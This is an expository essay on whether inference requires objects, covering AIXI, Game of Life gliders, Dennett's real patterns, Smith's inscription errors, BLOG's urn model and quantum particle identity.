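Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action in 2000 with a model called AIXI. It proceeds in cycles. In each one the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The environment is a program, and its prior weight is again 2 to the power of minus its length. AIXI chooses an action as follows:

1. It discards every environment program that would have given different observations or rewards in response to its past actions.
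2. For each possible policy, it calculates the total reward it would receive from each remaining program up to some future cycle, and adds up these totals using the programs' weights.
3. It takes the next action of the policy with the highest sum.

These steps don't mention objects either, but the agent loses much of the predictor's guarantee. Hutter imagines two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Action 1 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 0 does in the other. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must do as badly as possible in one of them, and a notion of objects wouldn't help it. Hutter does prove that no policy earns at least as much as AIXI in every environment and more in some.

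AIXI also has a Cartesian boundary, a fixed division between agent and environment that only predefined inputs and outputs can cross. Hutter represents the two as separate Turing machines with "mutually inaccessible work tapes". They communicate through two other tapes, one for actions and one for perceptions, and the designer decides what can be written on them. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "embedded" in its environment, but this means only that the two interact. *Embedded Agency* calls the model "dualistic" and compares its environment to something built with a slot for the agent.

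Suppose AIXI controls the robot whose arm pushes the ball. It can learn that certain pixels move when it sends certain commands, so it could predict the arm very well. It doesn't have to work out what counts as itself, or whether it is still the same agent after a software update, because the designer has settled both. AIXI therefore presupposes that the agent and its environment are distinct and stay distinct, although neither has to be a body. This assumption is false of a real robot, whose processor is part of the world, and it leads to failures that researchers began to study in detail after 2008.

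Hutter also noted that a real robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, before it has had time to learn that it needs recharging. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes or a protected childhood. But a reflex to return to its charger when the voltage drops could be enough, so the example doesn't show that the robot needs an inborn notion of bodies.

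Both theories concern how much data a reasoner needs and leave out how long it must calculate. Hutter considers a message encrypted by a common method based on large prime numbers. AIXI can learn to decrypt it from very little data, since the program that finds the primes and undoes the encryption is short, but running that program would take impossibly long. A bounded version of AIXI, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle, needs time on the order of t × 2^l, so each extra bit doubles the time. The theories therefore can't show whether a reasoner with limited computing power needs objects.

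### A glider on a grid

John Conway's Game of Life makes it easy to count how much calculation an object saves. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours that are on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off.

The glider, a pattern of five cells, returns to the same shape after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. *The Existence of Software* emphasises that the cells do not move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls the change from cells to gliders an "ontological shift". At the level of cells, nothing moves and the only individuals have fixed locations, whereas at the higher level the same glider travels across the grid.

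On a grid of 64 by 64 cells whose opposite edges are joined, a glider leaving on the right comes back on the left. Recording which cells are on takes 4,096 bits, and working out 100 steps takes 409,600 cell updates. If we know that the grid contains one glider and nothing else, 16 bits are enough: 6 for its row, 6 for its column and 4 for its form, since a glider can travel in four directions and goes through four shapes. After 100 steps it will be 25 cells further along the diagonal in its original shape, so a glider that starts in rows and columns 1 to 3 and heads down and to the right ends up in rows and columns 26 to 28.

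A program can get much of this saving without mentioning gliders. It can list the five cells that are on, at 12 bits each, and update only the cells near them. A glider always fits in a three-by-three square, so at most 25 cells could be on at the next step.

| Method | Storage for a lone glider | Work for 100 steps | If there is something in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every cell | 4,096 bits | 409,600 updates | still correct |
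| Update only cells near those that are on | 60 bits | at most 2,500 updates | still correct, with more updates |
| Move the glider | 16 bits | one short sum | can be wrong |

The glider method saves the most work over long periods. For a million steps, the second method needs up to 25 million updates, whereas with the glider we only have to divide a million by four and allow for the edges, which puts it 16 cells from where it started. We could get the same result without referring to a glider, with the rule that the whole picture shifts one cell diagonally every four steps. This rule fails when two gliders move in different directions, because we then have to divide the picture into parts and shift each in its own direction, which requires individuation.

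Suppose the glider starts with the middle cell of the top row, the right-hand cell of the second row and all three cells of the third row on. We put a block, a square of four cells that never changes if left alone, in rows 5 and 6 and columns 5 and 6. Someone who moves the glider 25 cells predicts a glider and a block after 100 steps. But the two collide at once, and after six steps every cell is off. If the block starts two columns further to the right, they also collide, but ten cells are on after twelve steps. A reasoner has to go back to the cells to find out what happens.

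After doing this once, the reasoner can add a rule that a glider and a block which meet in the first way both vanish, and apply it anywhere on the grid. Dennett quotes a similar rule about a pattern called an eater, which can consume a glider in four steps and then repair itself. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sorts the possible disturbances of a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't. Dennett notes that generalisations at this level need qualifications such as "usually" or "provided nothing encroaches". On a grid crowded with debris, the reasoner may spend most of its effort checking whether these qualifications hold.

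### Real patterns

Some people would say that a glider isn't a thing. Runestone Academy's *Realism* presents the argument that gliders are even less real than patterns that stay in place, because they don't keep the same cells. It replies that people don't keep the same cells either, and that we name hurricanes, which are only patterns in the flow of air.

Dennett's main concern was whether beliefs are real, and he used gliders as a simpler case. By his test, data contain a real pattern if some description of them takes fewer bits than listing them one by one, even if nobody ever finds that description. He illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, where random noise has changed some of the dots. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions separately takes more than 2,000 bits, compared with 900 for listing every dot. But an efficient code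 for "bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions, so the bars are real by his test. When the noise hides the bars completely, the code no longer saves any bits.

The description must belong to a system that can describe any data, since otherwise we could give a picture a one-letter name and call that a short description. A system with a short description for gliders can meet this condition if each description starts with one bit that shows whether a lone glider or a full list of cells follows. The lone glider then takes 17 bits instead of 4,096, and every other state of the grid takes one bit more than before.

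However, the test compares lengths, whereas gliders are useful mainly because they save calculation. The shortest description of a long film of the Game of Life may well be the rule and the first frame. This description is exact, covers every collision and doesn't mention gliders after that frame. By Solomonoff's measure, a program that tracks gliders has no advantage over it, and will often be longer because it needs extra rules for collisions. Dennett recognises that gliders save calculation, and remarks that predicting from the lowest level usually has an unbearable "computational cost", but he doesn't include this saving in his test.

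The test also doesn't distinguish objects from other patterns. Alternating bars are a real pattern, and so is a habit of talking about football on Mondays. A pattern can pass the test even if we can't count it or find it again. Dennett accepts that two people may find different real patterns in the same data. One might accept many errors to keep the pattern simple, while the other uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both could win money by betting on their predictions, and he thinks there may be no further fact about whose pattern is right. If that holds for objects, two reasoners could divide the world into different things without either being mistaken.

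### Whether cheap prediction needs objects

Prediction does not require bodies or lasting objects, at least for a reasoner with a single stream of data and unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner still has individuals, in the form of numbered symbols. Objects may be necessary for prediction when computing power is limited.

The first half, that predicting with little computation requires objects, is too strong. Tracking the glider reduces the computation, but so does skipping the empty parts of the grid. A program could also keep a table of what small squares of cells turn into, and look up any square it had already processed. The table would cover collisions as well as gliders, and its entries are regions of a fixed grid, which never move. The claim holds only if every method of this kind takes more computation than tracking objects, and the glider example doesn't show that.

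In Dennett's most impressive example, the saving in computation is much larger. In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and other patterns on a grid of about ten trillion cells and program it to play chess. An observer who recognised it as a chess computer could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. It's hard to believe that anyone could do this without some higher-level description. But that description refers to positions and moves, and a bishop in this computer is a coded symbol, not a body that slides across the grid.

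Even when separate bodies are present, ignoring them as individuals can take less effort than tracking them. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird has to follow each insect, while an anteater just averages over the area where the ants are. He suggests that for the anteater, "ant" is a mass noun like "water".

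## Programs that are given objects and programs that infer them, 1979 to 2023

Solomonoff's predictor can do without objects because it has unlimited computing power. Real computers have limited power, so from the 1970s many programmers saved effort by deciding what kinds of things there are before their program began to reason. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith objected that the objects in such a program belong to its designers. Some programmers have since supplied only the kinds in advance and left the program to infer how many things there are and which is which.

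### Common sense as a list of axioms

Naive physics is what people know about the physical world without having studied physics, such as that a full cup spills when it tips over. The essay *Naive Physics* traces the idea to the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and to a 1923 German book on the intelligence of schoolchildren. In the late 1970s the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed writing naive physics down for computers. *The Naive Physics Perplex* (Davis, 1998) describes his plan to build a formal theory of everything an untrained person knows about physics, organised in clusters of closely connected concepts and axioms. Later researchers worked on what Davis calls microworlds, each covering a small range of phenomena.

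Suppose a program has the axiom that if one thing rests on another and somebody carries the lower one away, the upper one goes with it. Given that cup C rests on tray T and that Anna has carried T to the kitchen, the program can infer in one step, without any experience of trays, that C is in the kitchen. But the programmer has already decided that the cup and the tray are two things, and that "C" stands for the same cup before and after the journey. If the cup arrives in three pieces, the program can't work out whether C still exists unless the programmer allowed for breakage.

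Ross (2023), in *A flexible, sloppy blob?*, explains that researchers worked this way because it was clear early on that a computer couldn't learn efficiently if it started with no categories for objects and processes. This is a reason for presupposing objects in the practical sense, but a weaker one than it first seemed. Ross notes that neural networks have since largely displaced hand-written physics, and engineers don't give image-recognition networks axioms about objects such as cups. They still choose a network's architecture and often the labels it learns, so it doesn't start from nothing. A learner evidently needs some initial structure, as Quine thought, but that structure doesn't have to consist of axioms about objects.

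Other designers write formal ontologies, which are explicit schemes of categories that let many programs share data. One example is Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), which Robert Arp, Barry Smith and Andrew Spear set out in a 2015 book. It distinguishes continuants, which persist through time, such as a patient or a kidney, from occurrents, which unfold in time, such as an operation. The scheme therefore includes lasting objects from the start. According to Ross, a main aim of BFO is to let different AI systems search and draw inferences across the same biomedical data. Without shared categories, one hospital's records might list tumours and another's might list episodes of tumour growth, and a program that added the two lists would get a meaningless total.

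Ross thinks this kind of work is closer to anthropology than to metaphysics, because its purpose is to let machines share concepts with the people who use them. This purpose also limits what the work can show about reasoning, because a program that reports to doctors needs the doctors' objects whether or not it could diagnose patients without them.

Even for that purpose, adequate categories are hard to write down. The London Review of Books' *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate* describes a standard medical terminology that classes arteries as soft tissue. This seems reasonable, but it makes a bulge in the aorta a soft tissue disorder, which is not how doctors think of it. The article also describes Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to express all of common sense in a form computers can use. To record that Martin Luther burned a papal bull, its designers had to distinguish the social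 event his followers attended from the combustion of the document. After more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc contained over 24 million facts but had not produced the hoped-for advance in machine understanding.

### Inscription errors

In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that designers who give a program their own objects easily misjudge what the program has achieved. Toribio (1999), in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, quotes his definition of an "inscription error", in which a theorist imposes on a computer system assumptions about what exists, then finds those assumptions in the system and treats them as a discovery. Toribio's example is AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that did surprisingly well at mathematics. Lenat later conceded that AM owed much of its success to the mathematical knowledge implicit in LISP, the programming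 language he wrote it in.

The same mistake is possible with a program that follows the rolling ball by storing one position and one speed. If its designer, who thinks of these two numbers as the ball, announces that the program has discovered a ball in the film, she has mistaken her own label for a finding. The program would process the numbers the same way if they recorded the price of bread and how fast it was rising.

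Ross applies the point to face recognition. A system could form its own concept of a face from patterns of colour, contrast and shadow. But he claims that in most working systems programmers have hard-coded the constraints that pick out faces, and only the user has the concept.

If Smith is right, the success of programs with built-in objects is poor evidence that reasoning requires objects, because the designers put the objects in. With programs that start from pixels, a researcher who finds a number inside a network that rises and falls with a ball's position still has to show that the network uses that number to keep track of the ball.

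Smith also objected that a system with a fixed stock of objects can't revise that stock. According to the London Review of Books, he later illustrated the problem with the islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario. Each island has a clear outline on a map, but an aerial photograph also shows the rock under the water, which makes it much harder to say where an island ends or how many there are. A program that starts from the map can reason about thirty islands, but if the water drops by a metre and two of them join, somebody has to give it a new map.

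In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith concluded that dividing the world into discrete objects is "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise on top of which intelligence runs". Mitchell quotes this in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* and adds that language models start with much of that achievement, because they learn from text people have written. For example, such a model doesn't have to discover cups, since its data already contain the word "cup".

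Dennett pointed out that people don't build up their stock of objects from almost nothing either, because natural selection and culture provide much of it. Ross replied on Smith's behalf that Smith wanted designers to assume as little as possible so that they would make fewer inscription errors, and wasn't trying to imitate biology. Dennett's point concerns the psychological sense of "presuppose", which Smith's claim about how to build machines doesn't address.

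### Objects from practical dealings

Smith's alternative begins with a world that isn't yet divided into objects, or even into a subject and the things it perceives. He thought physics described such a world. On his view, even classical physics deals with fields and with what happens at particular locations, and physicists introduce individuals only because they can't calculate anything without them. An agent has to do something similar, which Smith called registering the world. Toribio quotes him as using "register" to mean something like "parse, make sense of as, find there to be".

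An ordinary sunflower turns because sunlight drives it. Smith imagined a super-sunflower that keeps turning at the right rate when the sun disappears, so it faces the right way when the sun comes back. It must do extra work to stay aligned with something it has lost contact with, and it can get this wrong. For Smith, an agent begins to treat part of the world as an object when it loses contact with that part but still keeps track of it.

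But a clockwork motor that turned the flower fifteen degrees an hour would do just as well. Like the rule that pixel 9 lights up four frames after pixel 5, the motor needs some inner process that continues through the gap, but nothing that stands for the sun as one item among others. The example shows how an agent can stay coordinated with something absent, but not why the agent should count that thing or judge that it is the same one as before.

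Smith partly answered this by asking what sort of world makes objects useful. Ross explains Smith's answer with two extreme cases. In one, the world resembles a set of rigid gears with no gaps between them. A change anywhere instantly changes everything else, so anyone who knows the angle of one gear knows the angles of all the others and gains nothing by tracking each separately. In the other, every quantity varies smoothly and uniformly from place to place, so no patch is worth marking off from its neighbours.

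The actual world lies between these extremes, as Ross illustrates with prices. If a pizzeria in Cork puts up its prices, nearby fast-food shops will respond, clothes shops in Dublin will hardly react, and nothing will change in Cape Town. Smith called this looseness "flex". But the price of expensive seaside houses in Cork does affect the price of similar houses in Cape Town, so influence doesn't simply fade with distance. Smith called this unevenness "slop". An investor in such a world does better by distinguishing pizzas from houses and Cork from Dublin, and by keeping track of houses she isn't currently bidding for.

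Ross admits that flex and slop are metaphors and that Smith doesn't make clear whether objects require both. Still, the argument is a more general version of the one for tracking gliders. Tracking a glider is useful because what happens in its corner of the grid doesn't affect the other corners for many steps. Both arguments show only that dividing the world into units can be useful.

Toribio doubts that Smith started without assumptions. Smith called the part of the world that will become the subject the "s-region" and the part that will become its object the "o-region". She thinks these terms bring back the division he had promised to explain. She also compares his objects to the stable patterns that a dynamical system settles into. Such patterns can emerge only after someone has specified which quantities describe the system's state, such as position and speed.

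This objection refutes the claim that an agent can begin with no assumptions. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that an agent can begin without objects, because quantities that vary are objects at most in the logician's weak sense. Solomonoff's reasoner, for example, starts with only a sequence of symbols.

Toribio has another objection that matters more for inference. If an agent's objects are always provisional and depend on context, it is hard to see how one could stay fixed long enough to appear in two premises of the same argument. Smith answered that properties and relations come about in the same way as objects, through gradual stabilisation, but Toribio finds this too vague to solve the problem.

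### Ross's verdict

Ross considered Smith's book to test Baptiste Le Bihan and Adrien Barton's claim that schemes such as BFO show that traditional metaphysics is useful. He thinks Smith's book supports a link between AI and metaphysics much better than BFO does, because Smith explains what a mind gains by constructing objects. Ross also accepts that a machine might construct its objects by principles that don't come from physics, or that even conflict with it, and that this might work best. He suspects that people do the same, insofar as they construct objects at all.

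But Ross denies that this is metaphysics. He argues that Smith's metaphysics serves the designer of an AI system only as a reminder not to commit the system to particular objects in advance. She then needs a theory of how representations refer, which Smith doesn't supply. Ross compares the result to philosophical therapy, which relieves a worry without adding to knowledge. He makes the same complaint about Terence Horgan and Matjaž Potrč, who hold that the world contains exactly one object, the "blobject", but that it is still true in ordinary talk that there are eight chairs around a table.

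The verdict depends on a view that Ross and James Ladyman had defended in 2007, that metaphysics should show how the sciences fit together, with fundamental physics constraining the rest. Someone who doesn't share this view has little reason to accept the verdict. Even if Ross is right, objects could still be a product of reasoning, since he objects only to using the word "metaphysics" for an account of how reasoning produces them.

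### An urn with an unknown number of balls

Researchers in probability had meanwhile begun to treat some of these questions as ordinary inference problems. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced BLOG (short for "Bayesian logic"), a programming language for describing worlds whose objects aren't given to the program beforehand. In a survey of languages that combine logic with probability, Milch and Stuart Russell stress that a program may have to handle uncertainty about which objects exist, and not just about the properties of a fixed set of them. Radar operators face this problem when they don't know how many aircraft produced the blips on a screen.

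The standard example, in Ferris's lecture slides *BLOG*, is an urn that contains an unknown number of balls. Somebody draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this. The program has to estimate how many balls there are and whether the same ball came out twice. The programmer describes how the observations come about:

1. The urn gets some number of balls, with a stated probability for each number.
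2. Each ball is blue or green with equal probability.
3. On each draw, one of the balls comes out at random.
4. The observer notes the ball's colour, but gets it wrong one time in five.

Each possible outcome is a possible world, with a number of balls and a list of which ball came out on each draw. The description gives each world a prior probability. The program then discards the worlds that don't match the recorded colours and adds up the probabilities of the rest. Milch and colleagues proved that such a description determines a single probability distribution as long as the steps don't depend on one another in a circle, even when the number of objects varies between worlds and has no upper limit.

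For simplicity, suppose the urn holds one, two, three or four balls, with probability 1/4 each. The chance of drawing the same ball twice is then the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or about 0.52. The observer notes blue twice with probability 0.34 (half of 0.8² plus half of 0.2²) if the two draws produce the same ball, and 0.25 if they produce different balls. So two blue readings raise the probability that the same ball was drawn twice to about 0.60, and one blue and one green reading lower it to about 0.41.

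Ten readings also tell the program something about the number of balls:

| Balls in the urn | Before any draw | After ten blue readings | After five blue and five green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A mixture of colours doesn't completely rule out a single ball, because the observer might have misread its colour five times. The birdwatcher who wondered whether she had seen one raven or ten reasoned similarly, but she compared only two possibilities, while a BLOG model covers every way of assigning the draws to the balls. The model also drops Carnap's rule that different names refer to different individuals, because "the ball in draw 1" and "the ball in draw 2" may refer to the same ball.

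A programmer can't always list the observations in advance, as she can with the draws. Milch and colleagues therefore adapted Skolemization, a device from logic that replaces "there is something that is F" with a new name for such a thing. Their probabilistic version lets a user name things that appear in the evidence, such as the blips on the radar screen.

### What the programmer still decides

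A BLOG programmer doesn't have to specify how many objects there are or which observations come from the same one. In the urn example, the program infers both from the observed colours alone. This refutes the idea that a reasoner must individuate and reidentify things before it can learn from them. But the programmer has still specified that there are such things as balls.

*Urn large balls in Racket.Gamble* reproduces an example by Srivastava, Russell and colleagues that makes these decisions explicit. The programmer declares two types, Urn and Ball. The number of urns is drawn at random from a Poisson distribution with an average of five, and the number of balls in each urn is drawn from another Poisson distribution, whose average depends on whether the urn is large. A function called Source maps each ball to its urn. The program can infer that there are seven urns, but no evidence could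 lead it to infer a third type of thing or a ball that belongs to two urns.

Suppose the ten readings in our example came from a lamp that switches between blue and green. After five readings of each color, the program would still give a probability of about 0.95 to the urn containing more than one ball. Every possible world in its model contains balls, so the lamp hypothesis has a prior of zero. Smith would call it an inscription error to cite this result as evidence that there are balls, because the program inferred the number of balls but was given the type "ball".

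The programmer could add a hypothesis about a lamp with a prior above zero, and the readings would then count for or against it. She could keep adding hypotheses, including some with no lasting objects. In the limit she would have something like Solomonoff's sum over all programs, and the same problem of calculating it. Types shorten the calculation by ruling out most hypotheses in advance, which again supports only the practical sense of "presuppose".

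BLOG also leaves a logical presupposition in place. Its possible worlds are the structures that logicians use to interpret sentences with "some" and "all", and each structure has a set of distinct individuals. A BLOG program assigns probabilities to these structures, but what exists and what is identical to what are fixed within each one. BLOG therefore can't represent a world in which the number of islands is indefinite.

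### Names without a bearer

In ordinary logic, every name refers to exactly one thing. A programmer who uses "T" for the tray in the hall assumes that there is one tray there, but someone may have thrown it away, or there may be two. The program's internal state is the same in all three cases, so the role of "T" in the program's reasoning can't come from the tray.

One remedy is to replace the name with a description, as Bertrand Russell proposed in 1905. The program then stores the claim that there is exactly one tray in the hall and that the cup rests on it. If there is no tray, this claim is false but still makes sense, and the program can give it a probability. BLOG needs something similar for the objects it infers. When the average number of urns is five, there is about a 0.7% chance that there are none, and then "the urn that the first ball came from" refers to nothing.

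A description can also fit the wrong thing. Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes an example from Smith's 2019 book. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just beforehand, and the computer copies the file to the trickster's stick. According to Smith, the computer cannot distinguish "what is in the drive" from the particular stick the user meant.

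A serial number wouldn't fully solve this, because the trickster could copy that too, like the assistant who releases a duplicate ball behind the screen. But in a BLOG model, the programmer can write "the stick when the user clicked" and "the stick when copying began" as two descriptions and assign some probability that they refer to different sticks. The computer could then ask the user to check, even though it couldn't detect at that moment whether the stick had been swapped.

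Smith wanted more than this. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he wrote that for a system to register an object as an object, the difference between right and wrong "must matter, to it". The programmer could add a penalty for copying to the wrong stick, and the computer would then act as if it cared which stick it had. Smith would probably have replied that the penalty reflects only what matters to the programmer.

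## Quantum physics and the case against fundamental individuals, 1924 to 2023

Brian Cantwell Smith thought that physicists describe the world without individuals and introduce them only to make calculation possible. Ross agrees that objects no longer appear in the most general laws of physics, and calls this a shock to a tradition that mainly tried to say what objects are. If physicists can state such laws and draw predictions from them, inference about the world doesn't logically presuppose objects. But laws about quantum states still concern numbers and states, which are individuals in the logician's sense.

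In this debate "individual" usually means something stronger, an item with its own identity, so that swapping it for an exact duplicate would make a real difference even if nobody could detect it. The ball behind the screen is an individual in this sense if there is a fact about whether the same ball came out. Many physicists and philosophers have denied that electrons and photons are individuals.

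### Two particles in two boxes

Suppose two particles with the same mass, charge and spin are each in one of two boxes, and every possible arrangement is equally probable. If each particle has its own identity, "particle 1 on the left and particle 2 on the right" is a different arrangement from the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) compares this way of counting arrangements with the two that physicists use for quantum particles.

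| Particles | Possible arrangements | Probability that they share a box |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable | both left, both right, 1 left and 2 right, 2 left and 1 right | 1/2 |
| Bosons, such as photons | both left, both right, one in each | 2/3 |
| Fermions, such as electrons | one in each | 0 |

A box here stands for a single quantum state, which includes the direction of a particle's spin. Two electrons can be in the same cardboard box if their states differ. Carnap used the count for bosons when he gave equal weight to structures.

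Max Planck had needed the bosons' count in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot bodies. Saunders (2013), in *Indistinguishability*, gives his formula for the number of ways to spread N units of energy over C states:

(N + C − 1)! / (N! × (C − 1)!)

If it mattered which unit was in which state, the number of arrangements would be C^N. For ten units and two states, Planck's count gives 11 arrangements and this one gives 1,024. If all arrangements are equally likely, the chance of finding all ten units in the same state is 2/11 by Planck's count and 1/512 by the alternative. Planck's formula agreed with experiment, but the alternative worked only at high frequencies. In 1924 Satyendra Nath Bose derived Planck's law by treating light as particles that obey Planck's count, and Einstein applied the method to atoms.

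In 1931 Hermann Weyl compared two electrons to identical twins, neither of whom could ever say which twin he was, and concluded that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron".

### Whether the counting rules out identity

Particles don't need identities to produce the ordinary probability of 1/2, so Weyl's conclusion follows less easily. Saunders (2006), in *Are quantum particles objects?*, argues that we can treat the particles of classical physics as indistinguishable too. If we divide each box into 1,000 cells and record only how many particles each cell contains, there are 2,001,000 arrangements, and both particles are in the same box in 1,001,000 of them. The probability of sharing a box is about 0.5002, and it gets closer to 1/2 as the cells get smaller. In this example, the difference between 1/2 and 2/3 depends on how many states each box has, not on whether the particles have identities.

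Keeping track of identities can cause trouble in classical physics too. Suppose there is a litre of helium on each side of a partition, at the same temperature and pressure. If we count which atom is where, removing the partition multiplies the number of arrangements by 2^N for N atoms, because each atom can now be on either side. The entropy grows with the logarithm of that number, so it should rise. Yet putting the partition back restores the original macroscopic state. As Saunders explains, dividing the number of arrangements by N! removes the unwanted entropy, and ignoring which atom is which has roughly the same effect.

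The philosopher Steven French, however, points out that quantum statistics is compatible with particles that have identities, subject to certain caveats. Call the particles 1 and 2 again, and write LR for the state with 1 on the left and 2 on the right. Quantum states can be added and subtracted, so besides LL and RR we can form LR + RL and LR − RL (leaving out a numerical factor). Exchanging the particles doesn't change the first three of these states. It reverses the sign of the fourth, which makes no difference to any measurement. The laws also never take a pair of particles from the first three states to the fourth or back. Pairs confined to the first three states behave as bosons and share a box with probability 2/3, while pairs confined to the fourth behave as fermions. The particles can therefore have identities if we suppose that some states are unavailable to them.

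In 1988, French and Michael Redhead worked out one consequence of treating such particles as individuals. On the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, two of them have exactly the same properties and stand in the same relations to each other, so whatever makes them different things must lie outside physics, in what philosophers call "primitive thisness". Redhead and Paul Teller added that labelling the particles also lets us describe states that never occur, such as LR alone, and that nobody who believes in the labels can explain why these states never occur. Nick Huggett thought this mystery was an artefact of the notation. Another reply is that if the universe began in a state of the right kind, the laws would keep it there.

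The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as underdetermination, meaning that physics is compatible both with particles that have identities and with particles that don't. Physics therefore can't settle the matter for a realist who wants to know what electrons are. On the question of logical presupposition, however, the burden falls on anyone who claims that inference needs things with identities, because they have to rule out the version without them. A physicist can record "two on the left, none on the right" and calculate from that without labelling the particles.

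Such a record does refer to the left and right states. In a passage Saunders quotes, Quine suggested speaking of places as being in certain states, "rather than as being occupied by two things". Described this way, quantum physics resembles Carnap's coordinate languages, which kept positions but not bodies.

### Two electrons and no way to pick one

Saunders looked for a way to keep electrons as objects without primitive thisness. He started from Max Black's example of a universe that contains only two spheres, which share all their properties. Each sphere is some distance from the other but not from itself. Philosophers call things that differ only through such a relation weakly discernible. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins are always opposite, whatever direction a physicist measures both in. Each electron then has a spin opposite to the other's but not to its own.

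Muller and Saunders extended the argument to all fermions in *Discerning fermions*, and Muller and Seevinck extended it to other particles in *Discerning Elementary Particles* (2009). *Discerning "indistinguishable" quantum systems* (2014) offers a "friendly amendment" to these proofs and concludes that particles of every kind are always weakly discernible. But the distance between Black's spheres shows that there are two only if we have already assumed that there are two. *Identical quantum particles as distinguishable objects* (2019) raises a similar objection about particles. The relation holds between the labels 1 and 2 in the mathematics, and it discerns two particles only if we already assume that each label refers to a single particle.

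Even if the proofs succeed, they establish little more than how many particles there are. Nobody can use "has spin opposite to the other" to single out one electron, let alone find it again. Some logicians have therefore tried to separate counting from identity by defining quasi-sets, collections that have a definite number of members although it makes no sense to ask whether one member is the same as another. Similarly, a bank account can contain exactly two pounds even though there is no fact about which of them the owner paid in first.

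The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen objects that number and identity are connected by meaning, since to say that there are two things is to say that one is not the other. Logicians could answer by borrowing from Pruss's community, whose members say that it is chairing with intensity two. "It is electroning with intensity two" gives the number without implying that anything is distinct from anything else. The restriction to whole-number intensities is also easier to accept for electrons than for chairs, because quantum theory gives a reason for it.

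In recent years some philosophers have returned to a view closer to laboratory practice. An experimenter can easily distinguish an electron in her apparatus from one in the Andromeda galaxy by their locations. In *Quantum Individuality*, Dieks (2023) contrasts the older view with one on which particles are not fundamental but emergent, and are distinguishable and have identities once they emerge. On this approach the labels 1 and 2 never referred to the particles, so the proof that 1 and 2 have the same properties does not apply to the electron in Andromeda.

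Oddly, on this approach we can say that there are two electrons without being able to say which two. Two electrons in the lowest energy level of an atom have opposite spins, and we can describe them as one with spin up and one with spin down, or equally as one with spin left and one with spin right. Both descriptions fit the same joint state, and neither is a better way to pick out the two electrons. The number we assigned to Frege's pile of cards depended on how we divided it, but here the number is two under either description.

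Reidentification is no more secure. Suppose an electron with spin up collides with one with spin down, and the collision doesn't affect spin. The electron that comes out with spin up is then plausibly the one that went in with spin up. If both had spin up, there are two ways to match the outgoing electrons with the incoming ones. A reasoner who thinks that one of these matchings is correct, but doesn't know which, would add their probabilities, as the birdwatcher did with her stories about one raven and ten. At right angles to the original paths, each matching has the same probability p, so she would expect a total probability of 2p. Quantum theory instead combines the two possibilities before calculating a probability, and gives 0 for electrons with the same spin and 4p for identical bosons with the same spin.

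The assistant's duplicate ball never affected any prediction, but treating the identity of quantum particles as an ordinary unknown fact leads to false predictions. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics gives every electron a definite path, so there is always a fact about which is which. It gets the predictions right by adding a wave that guides the particles. A reasoner can therefore believe in lasting electrons, as long as she doesn't use their identities the way she would use those of ravens.

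### Structure without things

James Ladyman and Don Ross concluded in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go* that philosophers should stop trying to decide what kind of things particles are. Konstantinou (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Relations*, quotes their slogan, "There are no things. Structure is all there is." By structure they mean relations that determine what could or must happen as well as what does happen. They hold that this structure is fundamental and doesn't depend on the inner nature of the items it relates. Philosophers call this position ontic structural realism.

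According to Dicken (2008), physics was one of structural realists' two motives. The other was an old conflict about science. Its success suggests that its theories are roughly true, but scientists have abandoned many successful theories along with the things those theories described. Structural realists reply that the relations a theory describes tend to survive when the theory is replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* notes that Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth still works within its limits, although physicists have replaced his theory of gravity.

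Ross explains that he and Ladyman accept stones, chairs and particle accelerators as objects, and deny only that these objects are individuals. They treat them as real patterns, extending Dennett's idea about gliders and beliefs to everything the sciences describe. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman calls this idea central to their project. One science may treat a pattern as an individual while another ignores it, much as a reasoner can either track a glider or update the cells.

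Many philosophers object that there can't be relations without things that stand in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one reply, that we can study a relation without considering what it applies to. For example, we can know that if one thing is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, the first is larger than the third. But knowing what a relation would be like if it held doesn't explain how a world could consist only of relations.

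Ladyman and Ross's own reply is better. Konstantinou reports that they accept that the related things exist but derive them from the relations, and regard names and variables as "mere placeholders". For example, a figure could consist of two dots joined by a line, where being a dot is nothing more than being joined to the other dot. Swapping the dots would give the same figure, yet there are two of them. A structure can therefore have definite positions that have no identity outside it.

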